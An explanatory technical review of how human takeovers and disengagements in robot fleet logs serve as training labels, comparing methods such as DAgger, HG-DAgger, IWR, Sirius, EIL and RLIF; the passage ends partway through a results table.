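# Human takeovers and disengagements as failure labels in robot fleet data

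## What does a takeover record, and why use it as a label?

A robot fleet is a group of robots that work in parallel, usually with shared software. Each robot acts on its own most of the time under a policy, a learned rule that maps what the robot observes to its next action. An operator supervises one or more robots and can take control when something goes wrong, which is called a takeover. Research papers usually call this an intervention and call the operator an expert. A disengagement is any end to autonomous control, whether the operator or the robot's own software causes it.

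Operators take over to rescue the task. The robot's log also records the takeover, and researchers have built many training methods on these records. They reason that the robot was probably doing badly just before a person stepped in, and probably doing well enough if nobody did. A judgement inferred from what the operator did or did not do is an implicit label. It seems to take no extra work, because the operator was there anyway. Its accuracy depends on why people take over, how fast they react and whether they were watching at all.

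The logs are simple. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, trained policies on fleets of up to 96 two-armed robots. Thirty times a second, each robot receives images from three cameras and 16 position readings (seven joints per arm, plus two grippers), and the policy outputs 16 matching commands. In the training phase that used takeovers, the team stored every successful run whole and flagged each frame to show whether the policy or a person had chosen the action. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, logged the state, the action, the task reward and whether the step came from a demonstration, the robot or a takeover. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, pooled policy steps and takeover steps from 16 robots and labeled each episode as a success or failure at its end.

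None of these formats has a field for the operator's reason. The flag shows only the frame at which control switched from the policy to the human, and any further conclusion about the takeover is interpretation.

### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

Most such policies start from behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy recorded actions. People steer the robot through the task, and the recording is split into pairs of an observation o_t and the action a_t the person took at that moment. Training adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible by maximising the sum of log π(a_t | o_t) over all the pairs. This objective does not measure whether the task succeeded.

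Nearly every recent large-scale robot policy predicts a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, from one observation, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). These policies include vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In Yu and colleagues' fleet, one chunk holds 30 actions, or one second of movement.

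Cloning is weak because its recordings cover only the situations a competent person gets into. A small error takes the policy into a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to err again and move even further from them. This problem is called compounding error, and it is as old as cloning itself. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces it to work by Pomerleau in 1988.

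*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. If a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and runs for T steps with a loss of at most 1 per step, its total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T comes from the T chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the steps (up to T of them) that can go wrong afterwards. For a 300-step task with an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows an excess loss of 90, compared with an expected 0.3 mistakes per run if every mistake stayed isolated.

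This is a worst case, but the effect also appeared in practice in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game on a track that the kart can fall off, extra laps of expert driving did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were all much alike and had few examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of what to do when right up against one.

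Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions are continuous, as a robot's joint angles are, the extra error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With discrete actions it grows at most polynomially. The exponential growth can occur even in systems that damp out disturbances on their own, provided the cloned policy is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state. Demonstrations that spread widely enough limit the problem, and the paper's simulations suggest that action chunks and diffusion policies (which generate actions by refining random noise) do too. Lazzati and colleagues likewise find that chunking reduces compounding error, though they attribute part of its benefit to an effect like that of combining several models.

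So policies in 2026 still drift, though less than the kart did. On tasks that last three to five minutes, a policy that Wang and colleagues trained only on demonstrations scored 0.68 out of 1, while their reinforcement learning method scored 0.91. They attribute part of the gap to compounding error.

### DAgger and the burden of labelling

Ross and colleagues' answer was DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In the first round, the expert performs the task and a policy learns from the recording. In the second round, the policy performs the task, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state it reaches. These new pairs join the old data, a new policy trains on the whole set, and the cycle repeats. Over the rounds, the data come to cover the states that the policies reach, including those they reach by mistake. In the kart game, with one lap of training per round, after 15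 rounds the policy never fell off the track.

The bound on the extra cost also improves, and now grows with uTε, plus a constant, where u is the most a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. DAgger helps a great deal when the expert can repair a mistake within a few steps, because u is then small. But if the mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's advantage disappears.

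DAgger requires a lot of work from the person, though, because in its pure form it needs an expert action for every step. One four-hour training session on Wang and colleagues' 16 robots yielded about 60 robot-hours of data, or roughly 6.5 million steps at 30 steps a second.

Live labelling is awkward too. In the drone experiments of *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), the policy flew the drone while a pilot moved a joystick to indicate the correct controls, which the drone did not follow. To replace some of the missing feedback, the team drew a line on the video that moved left or right with the joystick. The pilot still had to react to the drone's often unexpected movements, and the reaction time added extra delay to the labels.

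Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues raise a similar objection for cars in *HG-DAgger*. People steer by feeling how the vehicle responds, so a driver whose commands take effect only some of the time, or never, gives worse labels. A half-trained policy is also driving a real car while the labels are collected. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) add in *Expert Intervention Learning* that many of the labels are wasted, because they concern states that neither the expert nor a good policy would visit.

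### The appeal of takeovers

A takeover avoids much of this. The operator acts only when it seems necessary, has full control and feels the robot respond normally. The corrective actions also start from a state the policy reached, which is the kind of state DAgger was designed to cover. Spencer and colleagues compare the operator to a driver supervising cruise control, who senses a skid, recovers the car and switches the system back on. Their one-tenth-scale car learned to take a sharp corner without collisions from 1,120 steps of driving, only 311 of them driven by a person. Behavioural cloning had not learned to do this after 1,680 steps, all driven by the person.

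Takeovers are also useful as labels because the outcome of an episode carries little information in a well-supervised fleet. Liu and colleagues report that robot and operator together completed the task every time, since the operator stepped in whenever a run was going wrong. If every run succeeds, a success label cannot separate good steps from poor ones, and the takeover may be the only sign in the log of where the trouble occurred. Liu and colleagues found that offline reinforcement learning, which tries to estimate the value of each action from stored data, struggled on such logs.

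The implicit label adds no work where the fleet needs supervision anyway. Otherwise, somebody has to stay available just to take over, and Yu and colleagues point out that it is hard to expand this supervision as the fleet grows. They used takeovers only in an initial phase. After that, the policy learned from the robots' own successful runs, and operators only marked each run as a success or failure and reset the scene.

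It also assumes human-gated control, where the person decides when control changes hands. Under robot-gated control, the robot's detector decides, so the timing of a handover reflects the detector's threshold and is not evidence of what the operator thought.

### Three claims in one label

People tend to speak of "the" intervention signal, but the implicit label bundles three separate claims:

1. The robot's steps just before the takeover were bad.
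2. The operator's actions after the takeover are good, and the policy should copy them.
3. Uncorrected stretches, meaning runs of steps under the policy's control in which no takeover occurred, are acceptable.

Spencer and colleagues write all three as inequalities. They learn a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and fix a threshold B. For the last steps before a takeover, Q(s, a) should exceed B. For the operator's steps, Q(s, a) should be lower than Q(s, a′) for every other action a′. For uncorrected steps, Q(s, a) should be at most B. An uncorrected action doesn't need to have the lowest Q, because the robot may well be doing something the operator would not have chosen.

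The inequalities are based on a model in which the operator has some region of "good enough" behaviour in mind, leaves the robot alone inside that region, takes over as soon as the robot leaves it, and steers the robot back. Each claim depends on a different part of this model.

The claim about bad steps assumes that the operator reacted to something the robot recently did. In practice, a method marks a fixed number of steps before each takeover, called the pre-takeover window, as bad. Liu and colleagues use 15 steps because their one operator took about two seconds to react. The assumption fails when the operator takes over purely out of caution or reacts slowly. A takeover also looks the same in the log whether the robot's latest action was a mistake or a sensible attempt to get out of a bad position.

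Training a robot to copy the operator assumes that the operator acts skillfully from the first moment of control. Yu and colleagues discard the start of every takeover because a person who has just grabbed the controls may hesitate or move abruptly. By contrast, the version of RECAP that Wang and colleagues tested treats every operator correction as positive, regardless of the learned value estimate for that step.

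The claim about uncorrected stretches assumes the most. It assumes that the operator was watching, could see any fault, and had an intervention threshold (how bad the behaviour has to look before that person takes over) low enough to act on it. If nobody was watching, the log shows no takeover whether or not the robot performed well. Uncorrected stretches also make up most of a typical log, so an error in this claim affects more data than an error in either of the others.

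A method doesn't have to rely on all three claims. HG-DAgger trains only on the operator's steps, so it needs only the second. An emergency stop is a disengagement with no corrective driving after it, so it can support only the first and third. Spencer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this is enough to learn a near-optimal policy. Wang and colleagues' own method relies on none of the three claims. It stores takeover steps as ordinary experience and uses the episode's success or failure as the label.

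### An example log

In an invented example, a robot arm has to move a bottle from a conveyor belt into a crate. The policy acts 5 times a second, and the episode lasts one minute, or 300 steps numbered 0 to 299. At step 170 the gripper closes off-centre and the bottle slowly begins to slip. The operator takes over at step 200, grips the bottle again, and hands back control at step 240. The robot then finishes the job. The training method uses a pre-takeover window of 15 steps, or three seconds.

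| Steps | In control | What was happening | Implicit label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–169 | Policy | Normal work | Acceptable (claim 3) |
| 170–184 | Policy | Bottle slipping | Acceptable (claim 3) |
| 185–199 | Policy | Bottle slipping | Bad (claim 1) |
| 200–239 | Operator | Correction | Good, to be copied (claim 2) |
| 240–299 | Policy | Normal work | Acceptable (claim 3) |

The log contains only the first two columns, alongside the camera images and joint positions. The third column is known here because the episode is made up. Together, the three claims label 245 steps acceptable, 15 bad and 40 good.

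Fifteen of the 245 "acceptable" steps, 170 to 184, belong to the error. The takeover delay, the time between the start of the robot's error and the takeover, was 30 steps or six seconds, and the window covered only the last 15 of them. A 30-step window would have matched the error exactly, but the log does not record when the error began, so the right length cannot be determined from it. An end-of-episode label would do no better at finding the slip, since the bottle reached the crate and the whole minute counts as a success.

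## How do imitation methods weight the data around a takeover?

Behavioural cloning cannot treat an action as bad, because its objective only makes recorded actions more probable. An imitation method can therefore use the labels in the example log only by changing how much each step counts. It multiplies each step's term by a weight w and maximises the sum of w · log π(a_t | o_t). In plain cloning every weight is 1. A weight of 0 drops the step, and a weight of 5 has the same effect as five copies of it. No weight is negative, so training can leave out a bad step but cannot teach the policy to avoid it.

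Most later work builds on the weighting schemes in HG-DAgger (2018), Intervention Weighted Regression (2020) and Sirius (2022), which differ mainly in how they treat the robot's own steps.

### HG-DAgger: train on the operator's steps only

HG-DAgger discards the steps where the policy drives. Kelly and colleagues first clone a policy from ordinary demonstrations, then alternate between driving and retraining, as in DAgger. Unlike in DAgger, the operator gives no labels while the policy drives, and each round adds only the steps from takeovers to the demonstrations.

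The method also uses the timing of each takeover, though not to train the policy. The policy is an ensemble of several neural networks, and where their outputs disagree, the training data are probably thin. Kelly and colleagues call the disagreement "doubt" and compute it as

d(o_t) = ‖diag(C_t)‖₂,

where C_t is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs. The diagonal of C_t holds the variance of each output, here steering and speed, and the formula takes the length of that list of variances. The software records the doubt at every takeover. The risk threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of these records, because the later takeovers come from policies that most resemble the final one. States with doubt at or below τ count as safe.

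In the driving task, a car had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. Each policy started from 10,000 steps of human driving, and five further rounds each added at most 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger's collision and road departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of DAgger or plain cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the drivers' share of control shrank, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the drivers' labels got worse.

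The threshold τ also separated risky starting positions from safer ones. All the test positions were awkward, with obstacles close ahead. The finished policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when it started from positions that τ marked as safe, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures per kilometre from the others. A threshold three times as high marked dangerous areas as safe, and one a third as high marked safe areas as dangerous.

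The team then repeated the comparison on a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. The cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger policy did each once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The reported rates imply that the first two policies drove only about a kilometre each, so HG-DAgger's lead over DAgger is a difference of two events. Kelly and colleagues say the data are too few for statistical significance, and the simulated results are the better evidence. They also rule out the method for settings where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

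### Intervention Weighted Regression: give takeovers half the weight

Many steering angles will keep a car on the road, but robot arms often have less room for error. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) call a part of a task a "bottleneck" if it requires a precise sequence of actions. One example is pushing a pod into a coffee machine, where a slightly misaligned pod hits the rim.

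The argument for giving takeovers extra weight is that cloned policies fail mostly near bottlenecks. Operators tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. A takeover therefore shows both where the bottleneck is and how to pass it, so the policy should learn those steps more thoroughly than the rest.

The robot's own steps teach the policy little about the task, but they stay in the data because they keep the new policy's behaviour close to the old one's, and so close to the states where corrections exist. Without them, the new policy may behave quite differently, reach unfamiliar states and make new mistakes that no takeover covers.

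Mandlekar and colleagues put this argument in mathematical form. They treat the operator as someone who shapes the distribution q of recorded trajectories τ (here a run of states and actions, not HG-DAgger's threshold) so as to maximise

E_q[log R(τ)] − KL(q ‖ p_π).

The first term rewards trajectories with a high return R. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q for moving away from p_π, the trajectories that the current policy produces. The policy then clones q, and the two steps alternate. Discarding every robot step, as HG-DAgger does, moves q a long way from p_π. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) instead assumes

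q(s, a) ∝ α ρ_I(s, a) + ρ_R(s, a),

where ρ_I covers the takeover steps, ρ_R covers the other steps, and α sets the priority of takeovers. The derivation does not fix α. Mandlekar and colleagues chose α = |D_R| / |D_I|, the number of other steps divided by the number of takeover steps, because it worked well across datasets without tuning. If each takeover step counts α times as much as any other step, the two groups have equal total weight. In practice, half of every training batch comes from each group.

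The IWR experiments used two simulated tasks, threading a rod through a ring and loading a coffee machine. Remote operators watched the arm in a web browser and took over by moving a smartphone. Each started with 30 demonstrations and went through three rounds, each ending when the new takeover steps reached about a third of the number of initial demonstration steps. For comparison, the operators also recorded an equal amount of extra data by giving complete demonstrations.

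| Training data | Threading, one operator | Coffee machine, three operators |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Extra complete demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Takeovers and robot steps, unweighted | 74.7% | Not tested |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Each figure averages three training runs and uses the best saved version of each policy, which flatters all the methods.

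The methods had also collected different data, because each round used the policy from the round before. To separate the two effects, Mandlekar and colleagues retrained the methods on one another's final datasets. IWR still reached 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on the coffee machine when trained on the data gathered with HG-DAgger, so its lead does not come from better data. It is less clear how much of the lead comes from the equal shares. When both were trained on the same threading data, IWR beat unweighted training by 10 points on one dataset, 7 on another and only 1 on the dataset gathered with IWR. Individual runs varied by several points, so keeping the robot's steps may account for a good part of the gain.

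### Sirius: four classes of step

IWR puts every step outside a takeover into one group, so demonstrations lose weight along with the robot's steps, and the robot's steps just before a takeover count as much as its best ones. Liu and colleagues changed both in Sirius, the method in *Robot Learning on the Job*. Sirius sorts steps into four classes: demonstration, takeover, pre-takeover (the 15 steps before each takeover) and robot (the policy's other steps).

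Let P(c) be the share of the dataset that belongs to class c, and P*(c) the share it ought to have. Every step in the class then gets the weight

w = P*(c) / P(c).

This is importance sampling, so on average the weighted loss equals the loss on a dataset with the shares P*. Liu and colleagues set the takeover share to one half, a figure they adapted from IWR, and the pre-takeover share to zero. Demonstrations keep their true share, and the robot class gets the rest.

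The 300-step log from the bottle example, plus 100 demonstration steps, gives the following weights:

| Class | Steps | Actual share P | Target share P* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Pre-takeover | 15 | 0.0375 | 0 | 0 |
| Demonstration | 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Robot | 245 | 0.6125 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The robot's target share is 1 − 0.50 − 0 − 0.25 = 0.25, so each robot step gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.6125, or about 0.41. On the same 400 steps, IWR would also give each takeover step a weight of 5, but every other step would get 0.56 (weights are scaled to average 1). Demonstrations would fall from 25% of the total weight to 14%, and the policy would still copy the 15 pre-takeover steps. HG-DAgger would keep 140 of the 400 steps, 71% of them demonstrations.

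Steps 170 to 184, the part of the slip that falls outside the window, keep a weight of 0.41. The weight on takeover steps rises as takeovers become rarer. If takeovers made up 2% of the data instead of 10%, each takeover step would have a weight of 25, and a clumsy correction would do more damage.

### Sirius's results and ablations

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on four tasks with one type of robot arm. The two simulated tasks were fitting a nut over a column, and assembling a small hook stand and then hanging a wrench on it. The two tasks on real hardware were placing two gears on their shafts and packing a coffee pod into a drawer. Each task started with 30 to 80 demonstrations, followed by three rounds of deployment and retraining with the same limit on takeover data as in the IWR study.

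Sirius outperformed IWR on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. Plain cloning did much worse, even on the data Sirius had collected, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to it copying the poor steps in the log. Takeovers also made up a smaller share of the steps each round, and that share fell faster with Sirius than with IWR.

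The simulation results are averages over three training runs, with 100 trials for each saved policy. The margin was larger on real robots, but that result comes from only one training run per method and 32 trials of the chosen policy. With 32 trials, a measured success rate of 70% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the trials. However, a single run doesn't show how much the result would change with retraining. One operator supervised each task, so the results may also reflect that person's skill and caution.

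For the ablations, Liu and colleagues used only first-round data from the two simulated tasks. The initial cloned policy had produced these data, so they did not favour Sirius. The team removed the special treatment of one class at a time:

- Without the demonstration class, demonstrations no longer kept their true share and counted for less.
- Without the takeover class, operator steps stayed at their small natural share.
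- Without the pre-takeover class, the 15 steps before each takeover counted as ordinary robot steps.

Performance fell in all three cases. The last result most directly supports the claim that the steps before a takeover are bad, or at least worse to copy than the robot's other steps. It doesn't show that every step was a mistake, because dropping a window of steps helps as long as the bad ones outweigh the good ones.

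The team also varied the takeover share, from its natural level up to the point where the robot class had no weight left. Performance peaked at one half on both tasks. Liu and colleagues argue that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections, while a larger one leaves too little variety in the training data. At the largest share, the policy learns only from demonstrations and takeovers, as in HG-DAgger, but with extra weight on the takeovers. Performance was lower there than at one half, which also supports Mandlekar and colleagues' case for keeping the robot's steps. But the test covered only two simulated tasks and one round of data, so it is weak evidence that one half is the right share elsewhere.

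A test of data storage supported the same conclusion. The team capped the memory at 500 trajectories and compared five rules for deciding which to delete. The best rule deleted the trajectories with the fewest takeovers first. Policies trained on what remained matched or beat those trained on everything, using 15% of the trajectories on the nut task and 30% on the hook task, and training converged twice as fast. Smooth runs mostly repeated what the policy could already do, while runs with takeovers covered a wider range of situations.

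### Use with vision-language-action models

All three methods predate the large VLAs, and their experiments used small networks trained for a single task. Researchers were still using the methods with VLAs in 2025 and 2026, often in altered form. RLinf's *Using HG-DAgger with Franka*, a software guide for training the VLAs π0 and π0.5 on a real arm, uses the original form of HG-DAgger and saves only the operator's steps. *SOP* (2026), a system that the robot company AgiBot built for robot fleets, uses a version with the same name that trains on takeovers together with the robot's own runs and older demonstrations. It sets the balance between new and old data based on each task's recent training losses, keeping each share between 20% and 80%.

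The one-half share also persists in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), whose Imit-DAgger update draws half of each batch from demonstrations and half from takeovers, and leaves out the robot's steps. In this work, one action chunk can contain both the robot's actions and the operator's, a complication that Sirius's classes avoid. A 50-step stretch therefore counts as a takeover if a person controlled at least 10 of the steps.

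Sirius's weighting has had mixed results on VLAs. *DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied it with a takeover share of one half to a VLA that controlled an arm and a many-fingered hand. It also discarded everything before the last takeover in each trial, rather than just a 15-step window. After three rounds, the policy pulled a tissue from its pack in 19 of 20 trials, against 16 without the weighting, and picked up a soft toy in 13 of 20, against 4. The difference of three successes could easily be chance, but the difference of nine is harder to dismiss. On the toy task, unweighted takeovers did no better than an equal number of ordinary demonstrations, which gave 7 successes.

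*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found no such benefit. After training on demonstrations, OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, succeeded in 40.5% of trials across four simulated tasks. Further training on takeover data gave 39.5% with Sirius's weighting and 39.0% with plain cloning. With Sirius's weighting, success rose on two tasks and fell by 10 points on each of the other two.

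When Xia and colleagues then trained on altered versions of three tasks, the Sirius-weighted policy's success on the original versions fell from 39.3% to 28%. They attribute the drop to the lack of any term that keeps the new policy close to the old one. In IWR, training on robot steps was meant to keep the two close, but here it evidently wasn't enough. Different starting points may explain part of the difference from *DexHiL*, whose policy began at 2 and 0 successes out of 20 and so had far more to gain from corrections.

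HG-DAgger now appears most often as a baseline for newer methods. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) ran it with π0.5 on eight real tasks. It averaged 22.1 successes in 30 trials, against 20.5 for the same model trained only on demonstrations. It improved results on six tasks and worsened them on two, including a pool shot that fell from 23 successes to 14. The shot depends on hitting the ball at exactly the right speed and may be over too quickly for an operator to correct. The paper's own reinforcement learning method, which also uses takeovers, succeeded in all 30 trials on every task.

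These comparisons come from teams with a rival method to promote, who had less reason to tune the baseline. Data collection times are easier to compare. In *HIL-UMI*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had people demonstrate a table-clearing task with a handheld gripper while the policy predicted actions without moving a robot. The person recorded extra data wherever the policy's predictions differed strongly from the demonstration. HG-DAgger scored about five points lower than the handheld method on a 100-point scale, which means little with ten trials per policy. But each frame took 413 milliseconds to collect with HG-DAgger, against 73 with the handheld method, because the robot had to run the task while a person watched.

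## How is a takeover turned into a penalty?

To steer a policy away from bad steps, which weighted cloning cannot do, training needs a function that scores actions. The policy can then pick a better action even if nobody demonstrated it. Takeovers can supply examples of bad actions. The methods below differ in what the score means and which steps they penalize.

### LaND: predicting disengagements

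*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) taught a small wheeled robot to drive along sidewalks, using its camera images, its steering commands and a flag for whether autonomy was on. A person followed with a remote control. If the robot hit an obstacle or entered the street or a driveway, or was about to, the person switched autonomy off, steered the robot back onto the sidewalk and switched autonomy on again.

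The method trains a neural network on these records. The network takes the current image and a sequence of H future steering commands, and predicts the probability d̂ that the robot will be disengaged at each of the H steps. The training loss is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gave a low probability to what happened. Because disengagements are rare, the team fills half of every batch with sequences that end in one. If the disengagement comes before step H, the team fills the remaining steps with random commands and labels them all as disengaged. This assumes that once the person steps in, the robot could not recover, whatever commands it followed.

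When the robot drives, a planner searches for the commands a that minimise

Σ_h [ d̂_{t+h} + α ‖a_{t+h} − g‖² ],

where g is the desired heading at a junction and α sets how much that heading matters. The test routes had no junctions, so the team set α to 0, which left avoiding disengagements as the only aim. The robot carries out the first command of the best sequence, and the planner starts again from the next image.

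The data covered 17.4 km of sidewalk over six hours, with one record every half metre and 1,926 disengagements, or about one every nine metres. Kahn and colleagues trained three methods on these data and tested them on 2.3 km of new sidewalk. LaND drove an average of 87.5 metres before a disengagement, behavioural cloning 13.4 metres, and a reinforcement learning method 2.0 metres. If each method drove the full route, LaND had about 26 disengagements and behavioural cloning about 170, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

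For cloning, the team removed all data within two metres of a disengagement, a filter much like Sirius's. But robots had done most of the driving in the dataset, so the cloned policy copied mediocre driving. LaND could use the same driving to learn which commands to avoid.

The reinforcement learning method did worst, even though its reward, −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise, was much like the one RLIF later used successfully. Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild the method from public components because its inventors had not released their code. They also trained it on a fixed dataset, while the inventors had let it collect its own data. The poor result may therefore be due more to how the method was trained than to its reward.

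In another test, LaND drove 1.3 km of new sidewalk, trained on the recording and drove the same stretch again. The average distance between disengagements rose from 101 to 218 metres. That is a drop from about 13 disengagements to 6 on a route it had just trained on, so it is only weak evidence of improvement elsewhere.

### Expert Intervention Learning: three losses

LaND uses the disengagement flag and ignores how the person steered afterwards. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) uses both. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, first described it in 2020, and their 2021 article extended the analysis. EIL learns the cost Q(s, a) from the three inequalities given earlier, and the policy always picks the action with the lowest cost. Each inequality becomes a loss:

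- For an uncorrected step: ℓ_good = max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
- For a pre-takeover step: ℓ_bad = max(0, B − Q(s, a))
- For an operator's step: ℓ_copy = Σ_{a′} max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

These are hinge losses, which are zero while the inequality holds and grow in proportion to the violation. If B is 0 and a pre-takeover step has a cost of −0.4, the loss is 0.4, and training raises the cost of that action in that state until it reaches 0. Training minimises ℓ_good + ℓ_bad + λ ℓ_copy, where λ weights copying the operator. Spencer and colleagues used λ = 1 and B = 0.

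The rest of the procedure follows DAgger's cycle, with takeovers in place of a label for every step. Spencer and colleagues prove that after N rounds, at least one of the policies has an expected loss, over the states it visits itself, of at most

ε_N + γ_N.

Here ε_N is the average loss of the best single Q, chosen in hindsight, and γ_N is the average regret, the extra loss from not knowing that Q in advance. The average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

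The same proof works for ℓ_good + ℓ_bad alone, which is why emergency stops can be enough. The result depends on several conditions:

- The operator must take over as soon as the robot leaves the "good enough" region, and never before.
- Some Q in the chosen family must be able to separate good steps from bad ones. Otherwise ε_N stays large however long training goes on.
- The losses must be convex in the parameters of Q, which neural networks generally violate. EIL can still train a neural network, but without the guarantee.

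The losses as written also allow a trivial solution. If the cost equals B everywhere, all three losses are zero, even though the cost cannot distinguish between actions. A low loss therefore does not prove that the policy is good, and an implementation needs to rule out this solution, for example by adding a safety margin to the inequalities.

### Can a policy learn avoidance by copying recoveries?

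Spencer and colleagues argue that a policy may copy every recovery perfectly and still keep getting into situations that need one. In their example, a small decision problem, the robot starts at a fork where left leads to a bad area and right avoids it. Whenever the robot goes left, the operator takes over and shows the way out.

HG-DAgger adds only the operator's steps to its data, and these all come after the robot has wrongly turned left. A policy that always turns left and then copies the rescue has a copying loss of zero, the same as a policy that turns right, so minimizing this loss does not favor the right turn. EIL's ℓ_bad term penalizes the left turn because it comes just before a takeover.

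This argument applies to takeover data on their own. But HG-DAgger starts from ordinary demonstrations, and one that passes through the fork would show the right turn.

The test on the one-tenth-scale car compared the two methods. The car chose among 64 short preset paths, and Q was a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the sharpness of the turn. Every method started with one complete demonstration of the corner. EIL marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. Spencer and colleagues based this number on how far ahead the car planned, about three metres, which usually took much longer to drive than the operator took to react.

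| Method | Operator's steps | All steps | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Behavioural cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

The step counts measure how much driving each method needed before the car reliably took the corner without a collision. Jerkiness, which is how quickly the steering angle changes, and distance to obstacles both describe the final policies.

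HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with less data than EIL and kept slightly further from obstacles, but its car weaved. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to its training data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, while EIL also learned from the smooth stretches where the operator had not intervened. If so, treating uncorrected steps as approved may have helped EIL as much as the penalty did, and the test cannot separate the two effects. The results also include no measure of variation between runs.

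In simulation, EIL needed fewer steps than HG-DAgger by both measures. But the simulated operator took over exactly when its cost function crossed a fixed threshold, so EIL's assumptions held by design. With a less consistent simulated operator, performance plateaued.

### RLIF: takeovers as the reward

EIL scores each step separately, so it needs a window to decide how far back the blame goes. Reinforcement learning can spread blame backwards without one. It uses a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. A reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. Training repeatedly moves Q(s, a) towards

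r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. This is a Bellman update. If a state has a low value, the actions that lead to it gradually get low values too. (In EIL, Q is a cost, so low is good. From here on, high is good.)

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used takeovers as the only source of reward. The step just before a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0. The robot's steps, the operator's steps and a small set of demonstrations are stored together. A standard algorithm called RLPD then trains a policy to maximise total reward, which means avoiding takeovers.

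Penalizing takeovers doesn't require the operator's corrections to be good. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. Copying that driver would teach the car to brake hard, while the penalty teaches it to avoid such situations.

The timing of the takeover does have to be informative, and Luo and colleagues describe it with a simple model:

P(takeover | s) = β if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ,
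P(takeover | s) = 1 − β otherwise.

The operator uses Q_ref, their judgement of how good each action is, to compare the action they would take, π_exp(s), with the policy's action, π(s). If their own action looks better by more than the intervention threshold δ, they take over with a high probability β, which was 0.95 in the experiments. Otherwise they take over with probability 1 − β. The model treats judgement and skill separately because people can often see that a robot is doing badly even if they could not do the task well themselves.

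Under this model, Luo and colleagues prove that

V* − V_RLIF ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ).

Each V is a policy's expected total reward on the real task, which the algorithm never observes. V* is for the best possible policy, V_exp is for the operator's own way of acting, and V_ref is for a policy that acts on the operator's judgement. ε is the rate at which the learned policy's action differs from the operator's or from the reference policy's, whichever rate is higher. The corresponding bound for DAgger has only V* − V_exp in place of the minimum. RLIF's policy can therefore be about as good as the operator's judgement, even if the operator is much worse at controlling the robot.

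The last term can be large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a disagreement rate of 0.5, the term adds 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 5 to the bound.

The proof assumes that β is above one half and that the operator would have no reason to take over from a policy that acts as they would. The model also assumes that unnecessary takeovers are equally likely at every acceptable step, so they don't make one acceptable action look worse than another. An operator who is nervous about a particular corner or object would break this assumption.

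### Does the timing carry the information?

Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation by comparing takeovers that followed their model ("value-based") with takeovers at random moments. The tasks were turning a pen with a 24-joint robot hand and making a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper move forward. They trained simulated operators at three levels of skill for each task.

| Task | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
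|---|---|---|---|
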